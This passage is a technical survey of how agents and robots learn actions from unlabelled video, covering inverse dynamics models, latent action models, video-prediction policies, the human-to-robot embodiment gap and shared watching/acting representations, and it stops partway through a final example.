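An inverse dynamics model infers which action led from one observation to the next. If a menu is closed in one screenshot and open in the next, someone probably clicked on it. Researchers train the model on a small set of recordings that include the actions, use it to label a much larger set of videos, and then train a policy on the labelled videos by ordinary behaviour cloning.

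This is worthwhile only if inferring a past action takes less data than predicting a future one. It usually does, because the inverse dynamics model can use what happened afterwards. For a clip with $T$ frames, it estimates

$$p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T),$$

whereas a policy has only $o_1,\dots,o_t$. In the video game Minecraft, for example, if the view swings to the left, the player must have moved the mouse to the left. To predict that movement in advance, a policy would have to work out what the player was about to look at.

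Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, were the first to do this on a very large scale. An earlier method, by Torabi and colleagues (2018), trained the inverse dynamics model on the policy's own attempts. Learning can stall with this method, because a policy that never opens a furnace in Minecraft, for example, produces no examples of opening one. Baker's team at OpenAI instead paid people to play the game while a program recorded their keyboard and mouse input.

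The researchers trained their best inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. On recordings it had not trained on, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. They then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet and kept about 70,000 usable hours. They used the model to label the actions in that video, then trained another model to imitate them.

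The cloned policy could cut down trees and turn the logs into planks, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person. But in an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most tools, while the paid players made 5.44. After further training to imitate recordings of people building houses, it also made wooden and stone tools.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the policy for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The most successful version had extra training beforehand on videos of the early game. In ten-minute games, it made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found diamonds almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for people given the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

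This stage took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play, so much of the policy's final skill came from practice. Practice alone achieved almost nothing, because getting a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a policy acting at random will practically never produce. In this case, the videos mainly gave the policy a starting point from which practice could work.

Training the inverse dynamics model on more than about 100 hours of logged play did little to improve the policies trained on its inferred labels. Baker and colleagues estimated that the data they actually needed cost only about $2,000.

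### From Minecraft to screen recordings

Researchers have applied the method to computer use because people upload huge numbers of software tutorials and computers respond to a click in much the same way every time. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) had a program browse live web pages and logged about 600,000 of its actions, with screenshots from before and after each. They trained an inverse dynamics model on this log. In a test on similar data, the model identified 91.7% of actions correctly, including details such as where a click landed. They then used it to label the actions in 53,125 tutorial videos.

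The researchers used the labels to train two small models and tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a real desktop. For comparison, they labelled the same videos with an existing method, TongUI, which had scored 72.3% in the labelling test. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed:

| Training labels | Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 27.3 |
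| From TongUI | 5.4 | 23.8 |
| From the inverse dynamics model | 13.0 | 31.1 |

UI-TARS, which was already trained for computer use, got worse when trained on the less accurate labels. Poor labels can still help a model that has not learned to click, but they can introduce mistakes into one that is already competent.

Song and colleagues also gave tutorials to larger models as worked examples, without training them. With screenshots alone, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 scored the same as without a tutorial, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Adding the inferred actions raised their scores by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, and adding a written reason for each action raised them by another 1.1 to 1.9. These gains are small, but they suggest that the models could make little use of the screenshots without a description of what the person was doing and why.

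Some actions are much harder to infer than others. The detector in *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found 76% of mouse clicks but only 8% of individual key presses, which often change little on the screen. Despite these gaps, training on 39,000 labelled videos raised a model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%.

Some actions, such as a copy command, have no visible effect until a later action, such as pasting. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes an inverse dynamics model that infers such actions by examining minutes of video at once. It labels the actions it is most confident about first and uses those labels to infer the rest. The company trained it on 40,000 hours of logged recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of video, and trained a policy on some of that labeled video. In mouse-control tests, training on inferred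 labels gave better results than training on the logged recordings. In typing tests, the policy improved more slowly with inferred labels, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

Most of these models cover one kind of activity, but open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* covers 29 PC games after training on only 267 hours of play. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, instead of training an inverse dynamics model. Gemini described and located each action in about 300,000 hours of tutorials, producing 12.7 million sequences of actions. More than 95% of 200 manually checked actions had the right details, but this kind of check can't measure how many actions Gemini missed.

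Some videos do show the actions, because the player displays a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 hours of such video from more than 1,000 games and trained a network that read the buttons with 96% accuracy. They hid the controller picture when training the policy, which could otherwise have learned to copy the picture instead of playing the game.

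An agent can also learn from a tutorial without recovering the actions in it. In *Video-as-Experience*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn a tutorial, including its narration, into written advice. Their agent completed 50.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 41.2% for the model it was built on. A version with three attempts but no tutorials reached 45.7%, so some of the gain came from other training and from letting the agent check its work and try again. The agent could already click and type, so it needed to learn only what to do.

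### Compressing the change between frames

*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains a model to infer the action between two screens and to predict the next screen from the current one and the action. A latent action model combines the same two tasks, but it can start without recorded actions because it learns its own code for what happened between two frames.

One network, $f$, receives the current frame $o_t$ and the next frame $o_{t+1}$ and outputs a short code $z_t$. A second network, $g$, receives only the current frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame:

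$$z_t=f(o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=g(o_t,z_t).$$

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the reconstruction error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\rVert^2 .$$

The code is meant to be too small to hold a whole picture, so it is best used to describe what changed. If only a hand moves, the code has to describe the hand's movement. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Researchers train a policy to predict the code from the current frame, then use a small set of recordings with known actions to train a decoder that converts codes into real commands.

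Two well-known systems use such codes. Genie (2024) learned to generate interactive environments from video. LAPA, a method for pretraining robot policies, learned codes from video of people handling objects. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* that LAPA's policy outperformed OpenVLA, a robot policy whose training data included the robot's actions.

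### When the code describes something else

The objective rewards the code for describing whatever changes the picture most, whether or not an action caused the change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a moving hand contributes 4 units of squared error between two frames, a shaking camera contributes 100, and the code can describe only one of them. Describing the hand leaves an error of 100 and describing the camera leaves an error of 4, so the code learns to describe the camera's movement.

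*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified, linear version of these models and connects it to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. If the background accounts for more of the variation than the actor does, the code may describe the background. Video from head-mounted cameras is particularly prone to this because the whole picture moves when the wearer's head turns.

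Nikulin and colleagues tested latent action models on four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, with moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. With these distractions, LAPO, a standard latent action model, did worse than cloning the few recordings that had known actions, so the large set of unlabelled video did not help. Changes to the model's design made it eight times easier to read the real actions from its latent actions, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than cloning.

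Using the known actions earlier helped most. When the researchers used labels for 2.5% of the data to train the code itself, and not just the decoder, performance rose 4.2-fold on average. The policy then scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy cloned from a full set of recorded actions.

The code can also describe the next frame itself, which makes prediction easy without encoding the action. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested LAPA for this with pairs of videos in which two different-looking robots made the same movement. They computed a code from robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, then had the model use it to predict the frame after robot A's current one. If the code described only the movement, the prediction should have shown robot A.

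The prediction looked like robot B. Compared with the model's normal reconstructions, it was 7.3 decibels worse as a picture of robot A (roughly five times the squared error), but only 1.9 decibels worse as a picture of robot B (roughly one and a half times). Nikulin and colleagues had found no evidence of this kind of copying in their own experiments and thought it unlikely with detailed images. Their models and data were different, so both results may be right, but a small code evidently does not always prevent copying.

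Lee and colleagues also prove, for the linear version, that when the background varies in enough ways, the best possible solution always includes some information about the next background. More video therefore won't fix the problem, because the objective itself is at fault. The remedies they examine all add some clue about which changes matter:

- processing the images first with a network that responds less to background clutter;
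- training the code to predict known actions, or optical flow (an estimate of how each part of the picture moves);
- computing the code from one view of a movement and using it to predict the next frame in another view.

In further tests on real robot video, these remedies reduced the copying and made the codes match real actions better.

A baby watching her own hand has less trouble telling which changes she caused. Her hand moves when she sends a command, while the curtain behind it moves regardless of her commands, so she can learn which movements are hers even if the curtain moves more. A latent action model trained only on video has no commands to compare with the movement, but the small set of labelled actions can serve the same purpose.

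### Predicting the video first

Another approach is to train a model to predict how a scene will unfold and then work out which actions would produce the predicted events. Given a picture of an egg beside a bowl and the instruction "crack the egg", the model generates the next few seconds of video. A second model, an inverse dynamics model trained on robot recordings, converts the video into commands. Its task is easier because the predicted frames already show what should happen.

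According to *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of the field by Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), Gen2Act (2025) comes closest to this description. It uses an existing video generator to turn a still image of the robot's surroundings into a clip of a person doing the task. To train the second model, Gen2Act's researchers generated such a clip from the first frame of each robot demonstration and paired it with the actions the robot had taken.

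Most systems in the survey don't produce a finished video. GR-1 (2024) learned to predict future frames from 800,000 clips of human activity, and the same network then learned from robot data to output actions as well. VPP (2024) feeds the internal activity of a fixed video generator to a policy. Mimic-video (2025) stops its generator partway, while the picture is still noisy, and uses the generator's activity at that point. The policy needs rough information about where objects are moving, and a sharp picture adds little to that.

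A prediction can include much more than a short code, such as how the egg white will run, but predicting all of it takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues also consider it an open problem how best to transfer what a video model has learned to a policy. The video model learns what usually happens in front of a camera, so it can generate a convincing clip of a hand lifting a heavy pan without any estimate of the force required.

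### Two grips that look the same

Suppose two people each hold an egg still between finger and thumb. The egg weighs 0.6 newtons (about 60 grams). If each fingertip presses with force $F$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, the egg stays up as long as

$$2\mu F\ge 0.6 .$$

With $\mu=0.5$, any force of at least 0.6 newtons is enough. One person presses with 2 newtons and the other with 20, and we will assume that neither force breaks the shell or visibly bends it, so the two videos are identical. For a video $V$,

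$$\frac{P(F=20\mid V)}{P(F=2\mid V)}=\frac{P(V\mid F=20)}{P(V\mid F=2)}\times\frac{P(F=20)}{P(F=2)}=1\times\frac{P(F=20)}{P(F=2)} .$$

The video gives no evidence about which grip was used. Every method in this section computes its answer from the frames, so it must give the same answer, or the same spread of answers, for both people. If both grips are equally common in its training data, an inverse dynamics model trained to minimise squared error will output 11 newtons, a force that neither person used. Training on more such videos can't bring its average squared error below 81. A latent code or a predicted video contains no more information about the force than the pixels do.

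The difference matters when a robot uses what it has learned. If its fingertips are smoother, with $\mu=0.1$, it needs at least 3 newtons of grip force. It will drop the egg with the first person's grip and hold it with the second's. If the next egg has a thinner shell, the second person's grip may crush it.

Later frames sometimes reveal the force, as when the shell breaks, just as pasting reveals an earlier copy command. But a force or command that never affects anything visible can't be recovered from the video. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is therefore described as outputting only inputs that are "visually implied by the frames". To learn the others, a machine needs another source of data, such as a force sensor.

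### What a person fills in

Someone watching these two people can't see the force either, but has picked up many eggs and can start from the force that worked before. That experience gives the last term in the equation above, the odds before watching the video.

An inverse dynamics model can serve much the same purpose. It also learns from actions paired with their visible results, then applies what it learned to video of someone else. Song and colleagues' program generated its own examples by clicking on things and recording what happened, much as a baby moves her fingers and watches them. If the training recordings included grip force, such a model could also learn that people usually hold eggs gently.

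The comparison is closest when the demonstrator and the learner act through the same controls. A Minecraft player and a Minecraft policy both use a mouse and keyboard, so the policy can take the same actions as the player. The inverse dynamics model therefore doesn't have to solve the correspondence problem of matching one body's movements to another's. With a video of a human hand, even if a model perfectly recovered the person's muscle commands, those commands could not control a two-fingered gripper.

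A person copying a friend only needs to find commands that work for their own body, even if these differ from the friend's. A wrong first guess at the force may do little harm, because they can feel the egg start to slip and press harder. An inverse dynamics model's guess, however, becomes a training label, which behaviour cloning treats as the action the demonstrator took.

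## Carrying a skill from a human body to a robot body

A robot can't carry out a person's muscle commands, so engineers who train robots on human video usually convert the person's movements into movements the robot can make. The differences between the two bodies, called the embodiment gap, make this difficult. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) define the gap more practically, as whatever stands between a model or data set that many robots could share and its use on a particular robot. They point out that two systems with the same success rate may have needed very different amounts of adjustment first.

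### How a hand differs from a gripper

Human and robot bodies differ most obviously in their joints. Hand-tracking software typically represents a human hand as 21 points, and the fingers can move largely independently. A simple robot gripper has two jaws that can only move together or apart.

Different fingers also touch objects differently. As Domae and colleagues note, a robot with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp to lift the same cup. Even two robots given the same instruction to move the hand 2 cm may press on the cup differently because their grippers and controllers differ.

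Most recent projects reduce the difference in viewpoint by using egocentric video, which comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task. A robot with a camera on its head or above the table sees its own arms from a similar angle, so it doesn't have to reinterpret hand movements seen from across a counter, as people do. Matching the two views can require careful camera alignment. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) describe spending hours on poor results before finding that something had bumped the camera mount.

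People also work faster than teleoperated robots. In *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a person needed 30 to 40 seconds to demonstrate a task by hand, while an operator needed 60 to 70 seconds through the robot. Demonstrators can carefully match the robot's speed and style, but *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limits how varied the recordings can be.

### Turning a hand into a gripper

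The usual remedy is to track the hand in three dimensions and convert its path into a path for the robot's end effector, the gripper or hand at the end of its arm. Software first estimates how the camera moved and where the hand was. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, then describe the wrist's movement relative to where it started. If $W_t$ is the position and orientation of the wrist in the room at time $t$, the model learns to predict

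$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}W_t .$$

If the wrist moves 10 cm forward while the wearer's head turns, the hand may slide across the image, but $\Delta W_t$ is still 10 cm forward. The robot's recordings can use the same format, so one model can train on both human and robot data. When the robot acts, a standard calculation gives the joint angles that put its end effector in the right place.

The fingers are harder to convert. For a two-jawed gripper, Wang and colleagues use the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

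$$g=\frac{d-d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}-d_{\text{closed}}},$$

where 0 means closed, 1 means open, and values outside that range count as 0 or 1. Suppose that 1 cm counts as closed and 9 cm as open. A person holding an egg with those fingertips 5 cm apart then gives $g=0.5$. If the robot's jaws open to 12 cm, half open is 6 cm and the egg falls out. Wang's robot avoids this problem by only ever opening or closing fully, but the formula contains no information about how hard to squeeze.

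Suppose a cook tucks one egg against her palm with her last three fingers and reaches for a second egg with her thumb and index finger 9 cm apart. The formula gives $g=1$, so a robot copying her opens its gripper and drops the first egg. A rule based on the other three fingers would keep the gripper closed, and the robot would hold the first egg but be unable to pick up the second. Her hand is doing two things at once and the gripper has only one opening, so no rule can copy both. The recording doesn't determine which one matters, so the engineer decides by choosing a rule, much as the programmer of Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's chess knight decided what counted as a good copy of the queen's path.

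To set the gripper's angle, Wang and colleagues line up its jaws with the knuckles at the base of the thumb and index finger, which stay well apart throughout a pinch. The fingertips nearly meet, which makes the angle between them more sensitive to tracking errors. If the tracker misplaces one fingertip sideways by 5 mm, the angle is off by about 4 degrees when the tips are 8 cm apart and 27 degrees when they are 1 cm apart. If the knuckles are 5 cm apart, the same error in a knuckle's position changes the angle by about 6 degrees.

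A more human-like robot hand leaves fewer choices about how to map human movements onto it. Zheng and colleagues mapped tracked finger movements onto a robot hand with 22 controllable joints. When they trained a version of the model on wrist movements alone, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early.

### Training on 20,000 hours of human video

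Zheng's team, from NVIDIA, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Maryland, trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops, workshops and other places. Software estimated the hand movements in most of the video from ordinary footage, and the estimates were noisy. Another 829 hours came from a headset that tracks hands more accurately.

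They trained versions on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and tested how well each predicted hand movements in 2,000 other recordings. The error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours:

$$L = 0.024-0.003\ln D .$$

The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the unit is presumably thousands of hours, because otherwise the squared error would be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. Each doubling of $D$ lowers the error by about 0.002, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

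This error concerns human hands, so the researchers also tested each version on a real robot. They first trained each version on teleoperated demonstrations of five tasks, including separating a card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 for the version trained on 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 for the one trained on 20,000 hours.

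In another experiment, the team added a middle training stage, using recordings of people (50 hours) and the robot (4 hours) doing similar tasks in front of matched cameras. The model could then learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing bottles, for which it had one robot demonstration per bottle. Versions that skipped either the large-scale human video or the middle stage failed.

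These experiments compare more human video with less, or with none. They don't show how the same amount of robot data would have done.

### Human video against robot data

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, made that comparison with 5,000 hours of each. Their team came from Peking University, the National University of Singapore, MIT, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and NVIDIA. They used a world-action model, which predicts both the coming video and the actions. Both versions then trained on the same 1,500 robot trajectories, 100 for each of 15 tasks. The researchers measured the error in predicting a robot's actions in other recordings of those 15 tasks and in recordings of 25 new tasks:

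| Training before the 1,500 robot trajectories | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General video model only | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

(The first row is calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.) Human video and robot data performed nearly equally well on the familiar tasks. On the new tasks, the error with human video was about 20% lower than with robot data, and robot data was only slightly better than no such training.

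The paper's abstract gives more striking numbers, with 24% lower error and success rates on a real robot that were 52.5% and 90% higher. All three compare human video with the general video model in the first row, although the abstract's phrase "the same amount of pretraining data" suggests a comparison with robot data. Success rose from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with unfamiliar ones, so those gains are in percentage points. The researchers report no real-robot trials of the version trained on robot data.

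A lower prediction error also doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish more tasks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, therefore repeated the comparison in a simulator, where each policy had to act on the results of its own movements. This is largely the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. They trained versions on 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours of each source, then gave each version 50 simulated robot demonstrations for each of 50 tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in surroundings that differed from the demonstrations:

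| Earlier training | New backgrounds and table surfaces | Also new lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 45.6 | 22.4 |
| 1,000 hours of human video | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 52.3 | 27.6 |

In the original surroundings, human video was ahead by 7.3 points at 5,000 hours. With 100 hours of each, robot data was slightly ahead in the changed surroundings. So human video had a moderate advantage in simulation once there was enough of it, but a much smaller one than the figures in the HumanScale abstract suggest.

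The team also trained an improved model on up to 50,000 hours of human video, but had no version trained on robot data to compare it with. The additional video mainly helped the policy cope with changes in its surroundings. Success with new backgrounds rose from 49.1% at 100 hours to 73.2%, while success in the original surroundings stayed between 87% and 89%.

### Why the wrong body can provide better data

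Robot data shows the right kind of body, but often in a narrow range of situations. Teleoperated robots mostly work at fixed stations on scripted tasks. HumanScale compared samples of about two hours each of human video and robot data, and found that the human video covered a wider range of hand positions, scenes and combinations of actions and objects. The later robot demonstrations can teach a policy how its gripper moves, but they cover only 15 tasks and can't include many kinds of kitchen.

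Part of human video's advantage is that it provides more examples per hour. In the 100-hour sets, the human video contained about 45,000 trajectories and the robot data about 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often sit idle. Comparing equal hours makes sense if recording time is the main constraint, but it means comparing sets in which human examples outnumber robot examples by more than five to one.

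Ma and colleagues tested the effect of task variety separately, using only human video. One 100-hour set covered 62 tasks and another covered 2,288. They enlarged both in steps to the same 5,000-hour set. Success rose more steeply in the series that started with 62 tasks. Since both series ended with the same data, this implies that narrow sets did worse than varied sets of the same size.

Variety doesn't help with everything, however. Sun's team, from Fudan University and Horizon Robotics, increased the number of tasks in their human video from 500 to 6,000. Their simulated robot got better at long tasks and at coping with change, but worse at precise work. With 2,000 or 4,000 hours of video in total, more video of the 500 most common tasks gave better results on several measures than video of a wider range of tasks.

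Doriwala and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, found a similar trade-off on a real robot. They added five hours of human demonstrations to five hours of robot data. In unfamiliar scenes, the success rate rose from 20% to 40% for putting objects in a container and from 30% to 45% for putting a cup on a saucer. In familiar scenes, it fell by ten percentage points on both tasks. They didn't test adding five more hours of robot data instead, so the gain in unfamiliar scenes may come partly from having more data of any kind.

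### Half an hour of video and no robot data

Every policy described so far in this section was also trained on robot demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland used none. For each of four tasks, a person wearing camera glasses recorded about 30 minutes of demonstrations. The resulting policies succeeded in 92.5% of real-robot trials, compared with 51.2% for a standard method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation.

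That comparison varies both the data and the learning method. In a fairer test of the data, limited to the task of serving bread, the researchers' own method succeeded 65% of the time when trained on teleoperation and 95% when trained on human video. People also demonstrate faster with their own bodies than they can by teleoperation, so 30 minutes of human video contains more demonstrations.

The method works largely because software removes much of the embodiment gap before training starts. It erases the person's arm from each image and draws a virtual gripper in its place. It also gives the policy the positions and angles of the hands and objects relative to one another. In a flower-watering task, a policy trained on unedited images of the person succeeded in 7.5% of trials. Adding the relative positions and angles raised this to 85%, and the full method reached 95%. Matching the robot's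 appearance was not enough, since a policy trained on images with a robot arm in them, but without the relative positions and angles, succeeded in only 32.5% of trials.

The hand positions have to be accurate. The glasses track hands with two cameras, so they can measure depth. When Wang's team replaced this tracker with three others that use a single ordinary camera, success on the bread task fell from 95% to 45%, 32.5% or 0%, depending on the tracker. Their estimates of the distance to the hand were off by 5 to 11 cm. Most existing video comes from a single camera, so these results don't show that a robot could learn equally well from half an hour of video found online.

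The method has other limits. It assumes that an object doesn't slip or turn once the robot has grasped it, and its precision levels off at about 1 cm. Although the policy needs no robot demonstrations, engineers still have to measure where each robot arm is relative to its camera.

### What human video did not replace

These projects mostly depend on estimates of the demonstrator's hand movements, although they are often described as learning from video. Ma and colleagues tested how much those estimates matter by training models on the same 1,000 hours of video with and without them. After further training on the usual robot demonstrations, the model trained on video alone succeeded in 13.0% of simulated trials with new backgrounds, while a model given hand movements for about half of the video succeeded in 34.8%. Sun and colleagues found that video without action labels was still useful,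 especially as preparation for training on labeled video.

This makes the training closer to behaviour cloning than to learning by watching. A hand tracker approximately records the action at each moment, and the engineers' conversion rule solves the correspondence problem for the robot.

Robot data was also hard to eliminate. Sun's team trained a real robot to fold cloth by combining 500 human demonstrations with a smaller number of robot demonstrations. With 100 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials in familiar conditions, but with only 20 it failed to learn the task usefully. Training first on a broad range of human video brought the success rate back to 80%, but that earlier training also included about 90 hours of robot data from other tasks. Doriwala and colleagues cite a Physical Intelligence study in which human video helped more when the model had trained on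 more varied robot data.

Contact remains a weak point even with far more video. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) gave video models a starting image and a record of how the person's hands would move, and had them predict the next 1.6 seconds of video. They scored how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. A perfect prediction would score about 0.9, because the software that finds the outlines makes mistakes.

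As the training video increased from 300 to 30,000 hours, the score for hands approached a limit of about 0.80, while the score for objects approached only about 0.57. The models had received the hand movements, so it isn't surprising that they drew the hands well. In one example, the hands were almost exactly in the right place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Making the model four times larger raised the estimated limit for objects by only 0.034.

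A robot policy may not need such accurate predictions, since it receives new images as it works. The result still suggests that recording more hands won't by itself teach a model what those hands do to objects. Dong and colleagues suggest two reasons. How an object responds depends on its weight, stiffness and friction, which a single image doesn't fully reveal, and the hand usually covers the place where it touches the object.

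## Whether artificial networks develop a shared code for seen and performed actions

A network trained on recordings of both people and robots might represent a person picking up an egg in the same way as its own robot picking one up. With this shared code, what it learned from the person could carry over to the robot. To test for a shared code, researchers have to compare patterns of activity across many units. Finding single units that respond in both cases isn't enough, because the same units process every image, so most of them change their activity in both cases and would count as mirror neurons under the usual definition.

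### One policy for people and robots

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared code in $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They recorded three to five hours of people doing each of four tasks, using a head camera and a camera on each wrist. Software tracked the hands in three dimensions, and the team described each step in words. They then trained the model on an equal mix of these recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. They treated the person as one more type of robot and added no step to make the model represent people and robots in the same way.

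In each task, the human recordings showed something that the robot recordings lacked:

| Task | Shown only by people | Score without human recordings | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

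The first two scores are the percentage of successful trials, and the others are the percentage of objects or eggs that the robot put in the right place. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but all four scores improved.

The egg task shows most clearly what the robot learned from the human recordings. It could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but without the recordings it chose between the two cartons more or less at random. It learned from the recordings which colour went in which carton. It learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, because it is hard to estimate from video how far a hand is open. In the published version of Kareer and colleagues' paper, human recordings also raised the score for sorting tools into a toolbox by 59 percentage points, but again the robot data already contained the individual movements.

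The human recordings helped the model with movement as well as planning. For the spice rack and the dresser, the model first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then outputs the movements to carry it out. The robot did best when both stages were trained on the human recordings. When only the planning stage was, the robot sometimes reached for bottles it had already put away.

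These gains depended on earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points, from a model with no robot training to the full $\pi_{0.5}$, which had trained on data from many types of robot. Human recordings did not help models that had trained on none or only a quarter of the variety in the robot data, but they clearly helped models that had trained on three quarters or more. In the egg task, more varied robot data soon stopped helping models trained without human recordings, but it kept helping models trained with them.

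*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) also compares the activity inside the models. For each human or robot example, the researchers averaged the outputs of the model's last vision-language layer, then plotted the averages in two dimensions, keeping similar patterns close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot examples formed separate clusters. As the pretraining became more varied, the clusters began to overlap. All the models were trained on the same human recordings, and only in the last stage, so the researchers conclude that the overlap came from the additional robot data.

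This looks like a shared code that nobody designed, but it may not be a code for movement. The averages covered the first 200 outputs, which Kareer and colleagues say correspond roughly to the task. The clusters could overlap because the model recognised egg-packing in both sets of recordings, even if it represented the movements of the hand and the gripper completely differently. The plot also doesn't show that the overlap caused the gains. Both increased as the pretraining became more varied, and that variety could have produced each of them separately.

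### Linking a network that watches to one that acts

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, tried to create a shared code deliberately. They started with two separately trained networks, one that identifies the action in a video and one that controls a simulated robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They left both networks unchanged and trained only two linear maps, which use weighted sums to convert each network's activity into a common format. On new examples, they could match the converted activity from one network to its correct counterpart from the other more than 60% of the time.

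They trained the maps with a contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs for being more alike than mismatched ones. Let $u_i$ be the converted pattern for watching example $i$, and $e_i$ the converted pattern for performing it. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,e_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_i,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(u_j,e_i)/\tau}}\right],$$

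where $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 for two patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses.

Suppose a batch contains three actions (opening a drawer, turning a tap and stacking cups) and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the pattern for seeing the drawer open has a similarity of 0.8 with the pattern for opening it and 0.5 with each of the patterns for performing the other two actions, the first fraction is 0.91 and adds only about 0.1 to the sum. If all three similarities are 0.8, the fraction is one third and adds 1.1. The matching pattern therefore has to be more similar than the others, not just highly similar. The second fraction makes the same comparison in the other direction, from performing to watching.

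This formula pulls together whatever examples the researchers pair, and nothing in it refers to movement. Zhu and colleagues paired examples that had the same written instruction, such as "open the top drawer", even if the movements differed. The network that controls the arm receives this instruction as an input, and the video network had learned to match videos to instructions. The two networks could therefore match through the instruction alone.

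Zhu and colleagues next trained the two networks together, adding the contrastive loss to each network's usual objective. The video network's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the robot's average success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. Success at sorting shapes rose from 49.3% to 66.7%, but success at sliding a block fell from 86.7% to 82.7%.

They also tried other ways of pairing the examples. If a shared code for movement caused the gains, pairing data from the same recording should work best, because the movement is identical. With the same $\tau$, this gave 72.9% for recognition and 88.1% for the robot, slightly worse than pairing by instruction. Pairing by broad type of task, so that opening the top drawer matched opening the bottom one, gave almost no benefit (71.6% and 85.7%). The ranking changed somewhat with other values of $\tau$, but identical movements had no consistent advantage.

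The paper describes this alignment as "exactly what biological mirror neurons do", but most of the mirror neurons that Pomper and colleagues recorded used different codes for watching and acting. The networks also had an easier task than a monkey watching a person. The videos showed the same simulated robot that the second network controlled, so the networks didn't have to match one kind of body to another.

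### An arm that learned from its own movements

An earlier system had experience more like that of a baby watching her own hand. Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, recorded a simulated robot arm as it pushed or grasped an object 100 times, and trained a network on 80 of these recordings. The network converted each camera image into a code $R_{\text{image}}$ and the arm's joint angles into a code $R_{\text{joint}}$, then blended them:

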